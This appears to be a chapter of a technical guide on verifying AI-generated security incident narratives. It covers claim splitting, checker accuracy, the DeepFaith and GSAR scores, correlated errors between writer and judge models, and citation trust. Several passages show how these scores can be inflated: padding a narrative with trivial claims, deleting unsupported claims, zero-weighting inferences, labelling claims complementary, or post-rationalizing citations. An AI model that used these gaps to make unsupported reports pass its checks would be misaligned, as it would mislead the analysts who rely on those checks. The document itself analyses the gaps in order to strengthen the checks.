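Analysts who read a narrative as a whole are likely to miss some of its unsupported claims, so a SOC can have software check the claims one at a time. Most such systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the narrative into atomic claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim needs to make sense alone, such as the name behind a pronoun.
3. Retrieve the records that bear on each claim.
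4. Judge whether those records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score or a decision about the whole narrative.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the method in *FActScore*. They had three AI systems write short biographies and paid annotators to check them against Wikipedia. Because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, the annotators split each biography into atomic facts, about 35 for a typical ChatGPT biography, and marked each one as supported or not. The FActScore is the share of facts that the source supports. ChatGPT averaged 58%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, averaged 72%.

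Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's average score to within two percentage points. That accuracy is less useful to a SOC, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and an analyst deciding whether to lock an account needs the verdict on one particular claim to be right.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but the constructed incident breaks all three. Analysts could argue about whether an unfamiliar address supports the word "attacker". The claim that the file server was untouched matters far more than the minute the email arrived. The hotel booking conflicts with what the other records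 seem to show.

### How a bad split changes a verdict

According to the phishing narrative, at 09:40 the attacker "signed in to her account from an unfamiliar address, and at 10:05 ran PowerShell on her laptop". A careless split would produce two claims, that someone signed in to her account at 09:40 and that PowerShell ran on her laptop at 10:05. The records support both, so the sentence would get a perfect score. The checker would be right about both claims, but it would not check whether the attacker was responsible, because the split left the attacker out.

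A pronoun with an unclear referent can cause similar errors. Suppose a narrative reads, "At 10:12 the laptop sent 40 MB to an outside host. It had started PowerShell seven minutes earlier." If the software replaces "It" with "the laptop", the endpoint monitor's record supports the claim, but if it substitutes "the outside host", no record does. If the software leaves the pronoun in place, a search for PowerShell at 10:05 will find the laptop's record, and the checker may accept the claim whichever machine the writer meant.

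*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example of a correct verdict based on an irrelevant source. The original sentence says that Miller "has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If the claim is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a fact-checker could find support for it in a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

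They also measured how often losing context affects the verdict on a claim. For each extracted claim, they wrote a version with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. Some of these differences may have arisen because the searches returned different pages, not because the meaning changed.

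The claim extractor Claimify first drops material that nobody could verify, then checks for ambiguous wording, and then splits each remaining sentence into claims. If the context doesn't settle an ambiguity, Claimify sets aside the whole sentence, including any clear parts. A SOC that used it would need to send those sentences to an analyst, since one of them may contain the main accusation.

The table compares Claimify with three other extractors on answers written by Microsoft Copilot. All four used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

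| Extractor | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable details that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the text, but they omit 44% of the checkable details, and later steps can't find errors in those details. DnD covers the most checkable details, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text.

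Splitting claims too finely can make a narrative look better supported than it is. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a claim about a ban on plastic bags in California could yield the claim that California exists. Similarly, "The email stole her password" could yield "There was an email" and "She had a password". Adding those two trivial facts to the eight claims in the phishing narrative would raise its share of supported claims from 50% to 60%.

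Serious splitting errors may be uncommon. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for answers to veterinary questions, reports problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 manually reviewed text segments. Correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. Splitting also removes links between events, which is why FActScore couldn't detect the shuffled stories in MontageLie. *ElementCheck* (2026) proposes reducing dependence on the split by checking a sentence's factual elements while keeping the sentence whole.

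### Matching records to claims

Splitting a text into smaller claims helps only if each claim comes with the right evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) took 399 complicated rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each claim. A model judged whole rumours more accurately when each smaller claim came with its own marked sentences. When each came with all of the rumour's evidence instead, splitting gave no improvement and often made the verdicts worse.

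So a checker assessing the claim about the 40 MB should receive the firewall entry rather than all six records. But narrow matching can hide evidence against a claim. A search for records of the 09:40 sign-in would probably miss the hotel booking, which has a different time and doesn't mention the account. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses "undercutter" for evidence that seems to support a claim but doesn't once the missing context is known. To find the booking, the software would need to search separately for innocent explanations, starting with who owns the unfamiliar address.

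A checker should also be able to answer "undecided". Akhter and colleagues found that when a model was unsure about a smaller claim, abstaining caused far fewer errors in the final verdict than a confident wrong answer did. "The file server was untouched" is undecided because the server's logs never arrived. A checker that can answer only "supported" or "unsupported" would mark both this claim and "The laptop sent 400 MB" as unsupported, although an analyst should look for the missing logs in the first case and correct the number in the second.

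Causal claims need more than a matching record. Riddell and colleagues' instructions for reviewing outage diagnoses include a checklist for judging whether the evidence is sufficient. It covers timing, frequency, mechanism, provenance, level of detail and whether the evidence can discriminate between explanations. The claim that the email was used to steal the password passes on timing, since the email came before the sign-in, but fails on mechanism because no record shows the employee's password being disclosed or captured.

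Ordinary programs can check some claims without a language model. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which uses formal logic to check financial claims against filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. A program could probably check times, data volumes and host names in an incident narrative in a similar way, but it would have to account for units. A program that treated "40 MB" and "40,000,000 bytes" as different amounts would reject a correct claim.

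### How accurate current checkers are

The standard test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing gives 50%.

Scores have risen slowly. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a model with one billion parameters, compared with 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checker seven times its size, and 75.9% for GPT-4o. In *GauntletScore* (November 2026), Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, reported 79.5% on the test's 29,320 claims, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. Some of the remaining errors are probably in the labels rather than the checkers, since Zhang and colleagues found unsupported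 sentences in summaries that people had approved.

GauntletScore combines three commercial models. Two check every claim against the document, and the third checks it too unless the first two both classify it as supported with high confidence. The system counts a contradiction only when two models flag it. The table compares GauntletScore with each of the first two models used alone.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
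|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% |

GauntletScore's rates give it a 36% chance of catching all four unsupported claims in the phishing narrative, if its errors are independent. If 5 of every 100 claims in a SOC's narratives were unsupported, it would catch about 4 of them but also wrongly flag about 17 of the other 95, so roughly four in five flags would be false. Analysts could easily start ignoring flags if that many were false, as they do with alerts.

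The dataset most like incident narratives pairs long news articles with summaries that are mostly right but sometimes contain one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of its 57 unsupported claims, and Reader A caught 21. Checking one sentence at a time helped the full system find details that reading the whole summary had missed. A simple rule for comparing numbers did worse, catching 29 unsupported claims across the whole test but rejecting 107 supported ones.

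Two checkers with similar accuracy can accept unsupported claims at very different rates. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23%. GPT-6 Astra is therefore the better choice for a SOC that mainly wants to stop unsupported claims. It costs 187 times as much as Jev, but checking a narrative with 20 claims still costs only about 18 cents.

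None of these scores comes from checking security logs. Logs should be easier to check in some ways because their fields are precise, but an entry such as "process started" gives little information about who started the process or why. One version of ThinkCheck also tended to accept claims that reused the document's wording. That would be a problem with logs, because a claim such as "The attacker ran PowerShell on her laptop at 10:05" can share nearly all its words with a log entry even when no record supports "the attacker".

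### DeepFaith's rewriting loop

*DeepFaith*, from July 2026, builds a check of this kind into the writing of incident reports. It takes its input from an automated defence system that draws a graph of programs, files and connections, estimates which stage an attack has reached and chooses a response. Another component picks out the parts of the graph and the times that best explain the decision. DeepFaith turns all this into labelled text fields, and a language model writes the report from them. The software then splits the report into claims and calculates its faithfulness:

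*F* = claims that match the evidence ÷ all claims

If *F* is below 0.8, the model writes the report again. The phishing narrative has an *F* of 0.50, so DeepFaith would reject it. But *F* is an average over all the claims, so adding twelve correct timestamps to the narrative would raise its *F* enough to pass.

In simulated attacks on a test network, DeepFaith's reports had an average *F* of 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same language model without the labelled fields, the instructions to keep to the evidence or the rewriting loop. The paper also reports that the rate of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08, but this is the same result, since that rate is 1 − *F*.

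Most of the improvement came before the verification and rewriting loop, since *F* was still 0.86 without it. The comparison also favours DeepFaith somewhat, because the plain model's claims were checked partly against estimated stage probabilities that it didn't receive. And *F* is used both to choose which reports to rewrite and to measure the final result, so if the software wrongly accepts a claim, the report passes without a rewrite and gets a higher score.

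A larger problem is that DeepFaith's evidence includes the output of other models alongside the graph and timestamps. These models supply the estimated stage of the attack, the chosen response and the reasons for it. In the paper's worked example, the stage estimator assigns a 78% probability to lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another. A report that describes the attack as being in that stage counts as faithful even if the estimator is wrong.

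Suppose a model in the constructed incident had labelled the 40 MB transfer as data theft. The claim that the laptop sent stolen company data would then match the evidence, and *F* would rise from four claims in eight to five in eight without any new records. DeepFaith passes the estimator's confidence to the writing model so that it can word claims more cautiously. That helps the reader, but the evidence for the theft would still be another model's estimate. A safer rule would be to check such claims against the original logs and report only that the estimator rated theft as likely.

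### GSAR's weighted score

A simple share of supported claims treats a log entry and a guess alike. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a more detailed score for AI agents that investigate system failures. Published by an Oracle engineer in April 2026, it has a language model act as judge and sort claims into four classes:

- **Grounded (G):** the evidence supports the claim.
- **Ungrounded (U):** the evidence doesn't support it.
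- **Contradicted (X):** the evidence conflicts with it.
- **Complementary (K):** the claim offers another valid perspective without repeating or contradicting the rest, such as a network fault as a second plausible cause of a delay.

Each claim also has a weight that depends on its type of evidence. By default, a direct match with a tool's output has a weight of 1, negative evidence 0.7 and an inference 0.6. If each letter stands for the total weight of the claims in that class, the score is

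*S* = (*G* + *K*) ÷ (*G* + *U* + *ρX* + *K*)

where *ρ* is a number from 0 to 1, set to 0.5 by default. A report with an *S* of at least 0.80 goes out unchanged. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites it from the same evidence. Below 0.65, the system revises its plan and investigates further, at most twice by default. The three levels make sense because rewriting takes one call to a model, while a new investigation may take dozens of searches.

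Kamelhar's worked example has five claims about an overloaded processor. The two grounded claims have a combined weight of 1.95, and a complementary claim weighs 0.85. An ungrounded inference and a contradicted claim weigh 0.6 each. *S* is 2.80 ÷ 3.70, or 0.757, and the model rewrites the report without the ungrounded and contradicted claims.

### Scoring the constructed incident

The phishing narrative has four supported facts, each with a weight of 1, and four unsupported inferences. Its *S* depends heavily on the weight given to each inference.

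| Weight of an inference | Calculation | *S* | What GSAR does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ÷ (4 + 4) | 0.50 | Investigates further |
| 0.6 | 4 ÷ (4 + 2.4) | 0.625 | Investigates further |
| 0.2 | 4 ÷ (4 + 0.8) | 0.83 | Sends the report out |
| 0 | 4 ÷ (4 + 0) | 1 | Sends the report out |
| 0.6, with one inference contradicted | 4 ÷ (4 + 1.8 + 0.3) | 0.656 | Rewrites the report |

This narrative scores better when inferences carry less weight. Kamelhar advises organisations with strict regulatory requirements to set the weight of inferences close to 0, so that a report must rely on what the tools observed. This works for grounded inferences, which then add nothing to the score. But an ungrounded inference counts only in the denominator, so reducing its weight means it lowers the score less. At a weight of 0, the inferences about the stolen password and the untouched file server drop out of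 the calculation, and the narrative gets a perfect score.

The last row is stranger, because disproving part of the story raises its score. Suppose the employee confirms that she signed in at 09:40 herself. The claim that an attacker signed in and ran PowerShell moves from ungrounded to contradicted, and *S* rises from 0.625 to 0.656. This crosses the 0.65 threshold, so GSAR would now only rewrite the report instead of investigating further.

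This result is consistent with all six properties that Kamelhar proves for *S*. One is that adding a contradicted claim never raises *S*, and here a fifth inference that the evidence contradicts would lower *S* from 0.625 to 0.597. Another is that deleting a contradicted claim raises *S*, and deleting the model's false claim about the attacker would raise it from 0.656 to 0.690. Neither property covers a claim that moves from ungrounded to contradicted. That move always reduces the denominator by (1 − *ρ*) times the claim's weight. Even at the highest permitted *ρ*, which is 1, a contradicted claim lowers the score only as much as an ungrounded one.

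A third property is that replacing a grounded tool match with a grounded inference lowers *S*. In the phishing narrative, this swap would lower it from 0.625 to 0.60. But the property applies only to grounded claims, so it doesn't prevent the perfect score at a weight of 0. The swap also lowers *S* only when the report has at least one ungrounded or contradicted claim, so a report made up entirely of grounded inferences still scores 1.

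The remaining properties also hold. *S* stays between 0 and 1, finding support for an ungrounded claim raises it, and a complementary claim can't add more than a grounded one of the same type. But the last property leaves another loophole, because the narrative would score 1 at any weight if the judge called all four unsupported inferences complementary.

A simple fix would be to apply the evidence weights only to grounded and complementary claims, count ungrounded claims as 1, and count contradicted claims as more than 1. If contradicted claims counted as 2, the phishing narrative would score 0.50 before the employee's phone call and 0.44 after it. The thresholds would need resetting, but the score would at least move in the right direction.

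### GSAR's tests on FEVER

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public collection of short claims that people have labelled as supported, refuted or undecidable using Wikipedia. FEVER doesn't include the problems found in incident data, such as clocks that disagree, logs that stop arriving and host names that are easy to confuse. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well GSAR would work in a SOC.

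In a run on 200 claims, the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, classed 44% of the undecidable claims as complementary, which counted in their favour. When Kamelhar removed the complementary class, the number of claims that passed fell from 100 to 18. Calling an undecidable claim another perspective doesn't make it safer to pass on, though Kamelhar presents the drop as evidence that the class is useful. In a later run on 1,000 claims, the same judge classed only 2.6% of the undecidable claims as complementary, so the 44% may have been peculiar to the earlier run.

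On the 200 claims, GSAR also labelled only 24% of refuted claims as contradicted with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 6% with Opus 4.7. Vectara's specialised detector flagged all the refuted claims, and RAGAS, which calculates a share of supported claims much as FActScore does, flagged 63%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GSAR because Vectara's detector had been trained on FEVER, and GSAR may have classed many of the other refuted claims as ungrounded, which would still have lowered their scores. With *ρ* at 0.5, labelling a refuted claim as ungrounded lowers *S* more than labelling it as contradicted.

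The most relevant test for incident narratives used multi-sentence summaries. Kamelhar told a model to write 200 of them and to include in each at least one confident claim that went beyond the evidence. The choice of judge made more difference than anything in GSAR's formula. GSAR sent out 135 of the 200 summaries unchanged with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 24 with Opus 4.7.

Kamelhar then had Opus 4.7 grade 50 of the summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged. The correlation between its grades and *S* was about −0.24, so summaries with higher scores tended to be slightly worse, though the margin of error just includes zero. For individual claims, the correlation was +0.53. Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.4 often counted statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded negative evidence, which raised *S* for summaries that also contained invented claims. An incident narrative could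 likewise score well despite describing a theft that never happened, if it also included several accurate statements about what is missing from the logs.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

Kamelhar recommends using different models to write a report and to judge it, so that the judge doesn't miss the same errors as the writer. This is sensible, but it may help less than hoped. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

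A model used as a judge will approve mistakes it shares. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. Using a judge from another provider may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between providers as within them. Even a different kind of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, a decision model, when grading work against a set of criteria.

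How much a second system helps depends on how often both systems accept the same unsupported claims. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only about 3%. If Jev accepted every unsupported claim that GPT-6 Astra did, both would accept 14%, and adding Jev would achieve nothing. The two systems disagreed on 15% of all claims, so their errors were not identical, but the share of unsupported claims that both accepted could be anywhere between about 3% and 14%.

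The writer and checker models are likely to share an error on a claim like the stolen password. Phishing emails often steal passwords, and both models have learned this from the same kinds of text, so a checker that relies on general knowledge will rate the claim as plausible. A SOC could make such errors harder to miss by requiring the checker to quote the record that supports each claim and using an ordinary program to confirm that the quoted text exists. The checker could still quote the email gateway's entry, but an analyst would see at once that it records only a delivery.

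### Claims the narrative never makes

All of these methods check the claims in the narrative, so removing claims can raise its score. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures precision but not recall, and that a text with fewer facts may therefore score higher. If a model deleted the four unsupported claims from the phishing narrative, both *F* and *S* would be 1, even with no mention of the hotel booking or the missing server logs. *SoK* notes that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states.

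DeepFaith's results show that an accurate report can still be incomplete. Reports filled in from fixed templates had the lowest rate of invented events, at 5.2%, slightly below DeepFaith's 6.1%, but they had a 22.5% error rate for leaving out critical evidence.

One remedy is to reverse the check and look for a claim that covers each record. DeepFaith measures the share of the evidence that appears in a report, though only *F* determines whether the model rewrites the report. The phishing narrative accurately reports four of its six records, or 67%. Listing the other two is more useful than giving the percentage, because those records, the hotel booking and the failed search of the file server, are the most likely to change the analyst's decision.

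The reverse check still covers only the records that somebody retrieved. To find the rest, an analyst needs questions that don't come from the narrative. Okada and colleagues wrote 755 checklist items to evaluate 50 reports, about 15 per report, focusing on the most important context in each. A checklist for suspicious sign-ins could ask where the employee was at the time, whether she opened the email, which scheduled jobs ran that morning and which sources had stopped sending logs. Asking where she was would lead the analyst to the travel system even if the model had never received the booking.

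## Showing sources, uncertainty and alternatives to the analyst

Automatic checks miss some unsupported claims, so the analyst still has to judge the narrative, and its layout can make that easier or harder. Most AI tools add citations to help. A citation should show a claim's provenance, the recorded path from the claim back to its source records.

### What a citation can get wrong

The constructed incident has only six records, so an ordinary program could catch a model citing record 7. Citing record 1 for the stolen password would be harder to catch, because that record exists but doesn't support the claim.

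A citation can also name a record that supports the claim but that the model never used. For example, the model could copy the size of a 40 MB transfer from a colleague's note on the ticket, then cite the firewall's entry because it contains the same number. That citation is still useful, since an analyst can open the entry and confirm the claim. But a model that routinely generates claims first and looks for citations afterward will tend to find records that share the claim's words, without searching for records that count against it.

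In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this "post-rationalization". Some systems do it by design, writing the whole answer before searching for sources. The researchers tested Command R+, a 2024 model trained to cite documents as it answers. They took a short cited phrase from one of its answers, pasted it at the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase had no context there, so the model should have ignored it.

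When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the doctored document 12% of the time if the researchers had picked that document at random, 57% if the document was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. This is good evidence that the model often chose citations by matching words. It doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalized, though the paper's abstract reads that way. The doctored documents did contain the phrase, and many were about the right topic, so some of those citations may have been reasonable. The researchers also tested only one model.

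A SOC can run a simpler test on its own system by changing the firewall's entry from 40 MB to 90 MB and generating the narrative again. If the model still writes "40 MB" and cites the firewall, the number came from a source other than that entry.

### Choosing the sources before writing

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a method called CAMS that ties each claim to its source before any writing starts. It came out in June 2026 and has five stages:

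1. **Extraction:** A language model splits each document into atomic claims and copies out the exact words behind each one. An ordinary program finds those words in the document and stores their position. If it can't find them, it drops the claim.
2. **Conflict detection:** Software groups claims that mean the same thing, so one claim can have sources in several documents. "30 killed" and "47 killed" look much alike to such software, so a second model has to confirm that each claim implies the other. The same kind of model then looks for contradictions between similar claims that stayed separate and between claims that share a name or number.
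3. **Selection:** A program scores each group of claims for importance and for how well its quotations support it. It subtracts points for overlap with claims it has already chosen. If two groups conflict, the summary should give both sides.
4. **Rewriting:** A language model receives only the chosen claims, each with an identifier, and must end every sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used. A stored table connects these to the quotations.
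5. **Verification:** Another model checks whether the quotations support the sentence as a whole and each smaller fact in it. The system tries to repair a sentence that fails, and deletes it if the repair doesn't work.

Every sentence therefore leads to a real piece of source text, however badly the models perform. Guan adds that the text may not support the sentence. A model can misread a passage, replace a pronoun with the wrong name, or merge two slightly different claims, and the verifier can approve the result.

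The table compares CAMS with a language model that writes a summary and cites whole passages, and with Attribute First, an earlier method that writes from short passages it selects from the source. The faithfulness score has a maximum of 1 and comes from AlignScore, the sentence checker from the MontageLie test.

| Measure | Language model alone | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
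| Citations that support their sentence | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Conflicts between sources that the summary reported | 18% | 22% | 61% |
| Time a person needed to check a claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |

Human annotators judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system wrote them, and their ranking of the systems matched the automatic one. This makes it less likely that CAMS scored well only because its verifier resembles the models that graded it.

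Choosing sources first explains only part of this. In a version that used the same claims but added citations after writing, 79% of citations supported their sentence, compared with 84% when sources were chosen first. The bigger difference was that 11% of the sentences in that version had no citation. Much of the reduction in checking time also came from pointing to a short passage instead of a long one, which other methods can do too.

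Guan tested CAMS only on English news, and two of its design choices would cause problems with security records. The selection step gives more weight to claims that several documents repeat, so it would favor a claim made in two alerts based on the same log over the hotel booking, which appears in one record. The annotators counted a conflict only when two documents gave incompatible values for the same detail, such as a death toll. The booking suggests a different explanation for the sign-in without contradicting it in that sense, so a search for contradictions would probably miss it.

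### Citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant

Making sources quick to check helps only if someone checks them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For about half of those who saw citations, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

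People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although relevant ones raised trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much (7.55) as answers with no citations (7.73). Seeing the address therefore seems to have been enough to remove the extra trust that random citations brought.

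A bad citation would be harder to spot in a SOC than in an answer about tax, where a link to a gardening page is obviously wrong. A link to the email gateway's entry looks right under a claim about a stolen password, even if the entry doesn't support the claim.

### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, directly measured whether people follow wrong answers, which trust ratings don't show. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both, and everyone saw every combination. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

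| What people saw | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with bare answers when they were wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. An incident narrative with citations is most like the last row, which combines an explanation with sources. In that case, people followed wrong answers nearly as often as when they saw neither, so adding the explanation cancelled most of the reduction that sources had produced.

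Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence in their own answers rose from 4.9 with the bare answer to 5.4 with sources and 5.6 with both. Only 32% of the answers given with sources were correct, and only 23% of those given with both. People who saw both were much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (26% compared with 65%).

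Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People still followed 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference.

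### What US intelligence agencies require

Intelligence analysts also write for readers who can't check everything. After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, the United States introduced formal rules for intelligence analysts' reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out these rules in directives.

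ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, gives analysts fixed words for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 distinguishes how likely an analyst judges an event to be from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement, and forbids putting both in one sentence. An analyst could think it unlikely that anyone accessed the file server, but have low confidence in that judgement because the logs are missing. If the analyst wrote "We have low confidence that access is unlikely", a reader couldn't tell whether the likelihood or the confidence was low.

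ICD 203 also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills a gap in the information, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives and name the evidence that would change their minds. Reports should open with the main message, and analysts shouldn't avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong. An incident account that only lists uncertainties would meet neither of these last two requirements.

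ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires analysts to add a numbered reference whenever a judgement depends on a source. They should cite the most original source available, which for a SOC means the firewall's log entry rather than another model's summary of it. If the source's relevance wouldn't be clear to someone who opened it, the report must explain the connection. ICD 206 also strongly encourages a short statement of which sources matter most, which confirm each other and which conflict. If a source might disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year, which is a sensible rule for logs that a SOC regularly deletes.

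ICD 206 tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources and not to add references merely to show how widely they searched. This rule suits incident work less well, because the reader in a SOC needs to know which searches found nothing and which sources nobody queried. These can go in a separate list, where they won't look like support for the claims.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method for comparing alternatives is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed after a career at the CIA. An analyst lists mutually exclusive explanations and the evidence that bears on them, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation. Next the analyst removes items that fit every explanation equally well, adds up only the inconsistencies, and judges the explanation with the fewest to be the most likely. Finally, the analyst tests how far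 the result depends on a few critical items, reports the relative likelihood of every explanation, and lists future evidence that would change the conclusion.

The table applies the ratings to the question of who signed in to the employee's account at 09:40.

| Record | The employee | Someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspicious email | Neutral | Consistent |
| 2. Unfamiliar address | Inconsistent | Consistent |
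| 3. PowerShell process | Neutral | Neutral |
| 4. Transfer of 40 MB | Neutral | Neutral |
| 5. Missing server logs | Neutral | Neutral |
| 6. Hotel booking | Highly consistent | Inconsistent |

The table clearly shows that three of the six records have little bearing on who signed in, which the original narrative obscured. But counting inconsistencies gives a tie, with one for each explanation, which is a poor summary of the evidence. The unfamiliar address belonged to her hotel, so the booking explains the only record against her. Rating the records one at a time hides this connection. The count also leaves out how strongly a record supports an explanation, so a rating of "highly consistent" doesn't affect the result.

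Another weakness of ACH is that it departs from Bayes' theorem when some explanations start out much more probable than others (Dhami, 2019). This is normal in a SOC, where most alerts are harmless.

The experiments don't support Heuer's description of his own method, in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), as "surprisingly effective" and "proven". In one, 50 British intelligence analysts had to estimate which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common twelve characteristics were in it. Half had just learned ACH and had to use it.

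The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The ACH group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH did help analysts recognise which characteristics were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. The correlation between analysts' ratings and the correct values was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it.

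Simple arithmetic worked better. Adjusting each analyst's four estimates to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and then averaging the estimates of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging across just two or three analysts achieved most of the gain from that second step, and a SOC could manage that for a serious incident.

Other experiments also found limited or no benefit from ACH. Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced non-analysts' tendency to favour confirming evidence, but not analysts'. In 2019, Whitesmith found no reduction. In 2020, Maegherman and colleagues taught ACH to some of 191 law students, who then judged a suspect's guilt much as the untrained students did. Only about a third of the trained students reported using the table.

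Most analysts may not have the habit that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is meant to correct, which is relying only on evidence that supports an explanation. In a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, only 19% did this, while 66% weighed evidence both for and against each explanation. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds changed their choice when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only three of the nine who counted just the inconsistencies did so, though that is a small group.

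These tests used small, tidy problems that supplied the explanations in advance. They don't show whether ACH helps an analyst think of an explanation that a narrative left out, which may be its most useful function in a SOC. ACH also leaves a record of the reasoning that a colleague can challenge. An analyst can keep both benefits by drawing up the table and skipping the count.

### The incident with its evidence showing

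The following account of the constructed incident borrows from both directives. It opens with the decision, separates observations from inferences, and uses "likely" to mean 55% to 80%.

> The recommended first step is to call the employee before locking her account. She likely signed in herself, but the records do not explain the transfer from her laptop. The email gateway delivered a suspicious email to her at 09:02 (record 1). Someone signed in to her account at 09:40 (record 2) from the network of a hotel where she had a booking (record 6). PowerShell started on her laptop at 10:05 (record 3), and the laptop sent 40 MB to an outside host at 10:12 (record 4). The inference that she made the 09:40 sign-in rests on the hotel network (records 2 and 6) and assumes that she was staying there as booked. Alternatively, someone got her password, perhaps through the email, and used the same hotel's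 network. The 40 MB could then be stolen data. No record shows that she opened the email. The file server's logs had stopped arriving (record 5), so nobody can tell yet whether anyone accessed it. The next checks are to ask her whether she signed in and where her laptop is, and to find the program that opened the 10:12 connection.

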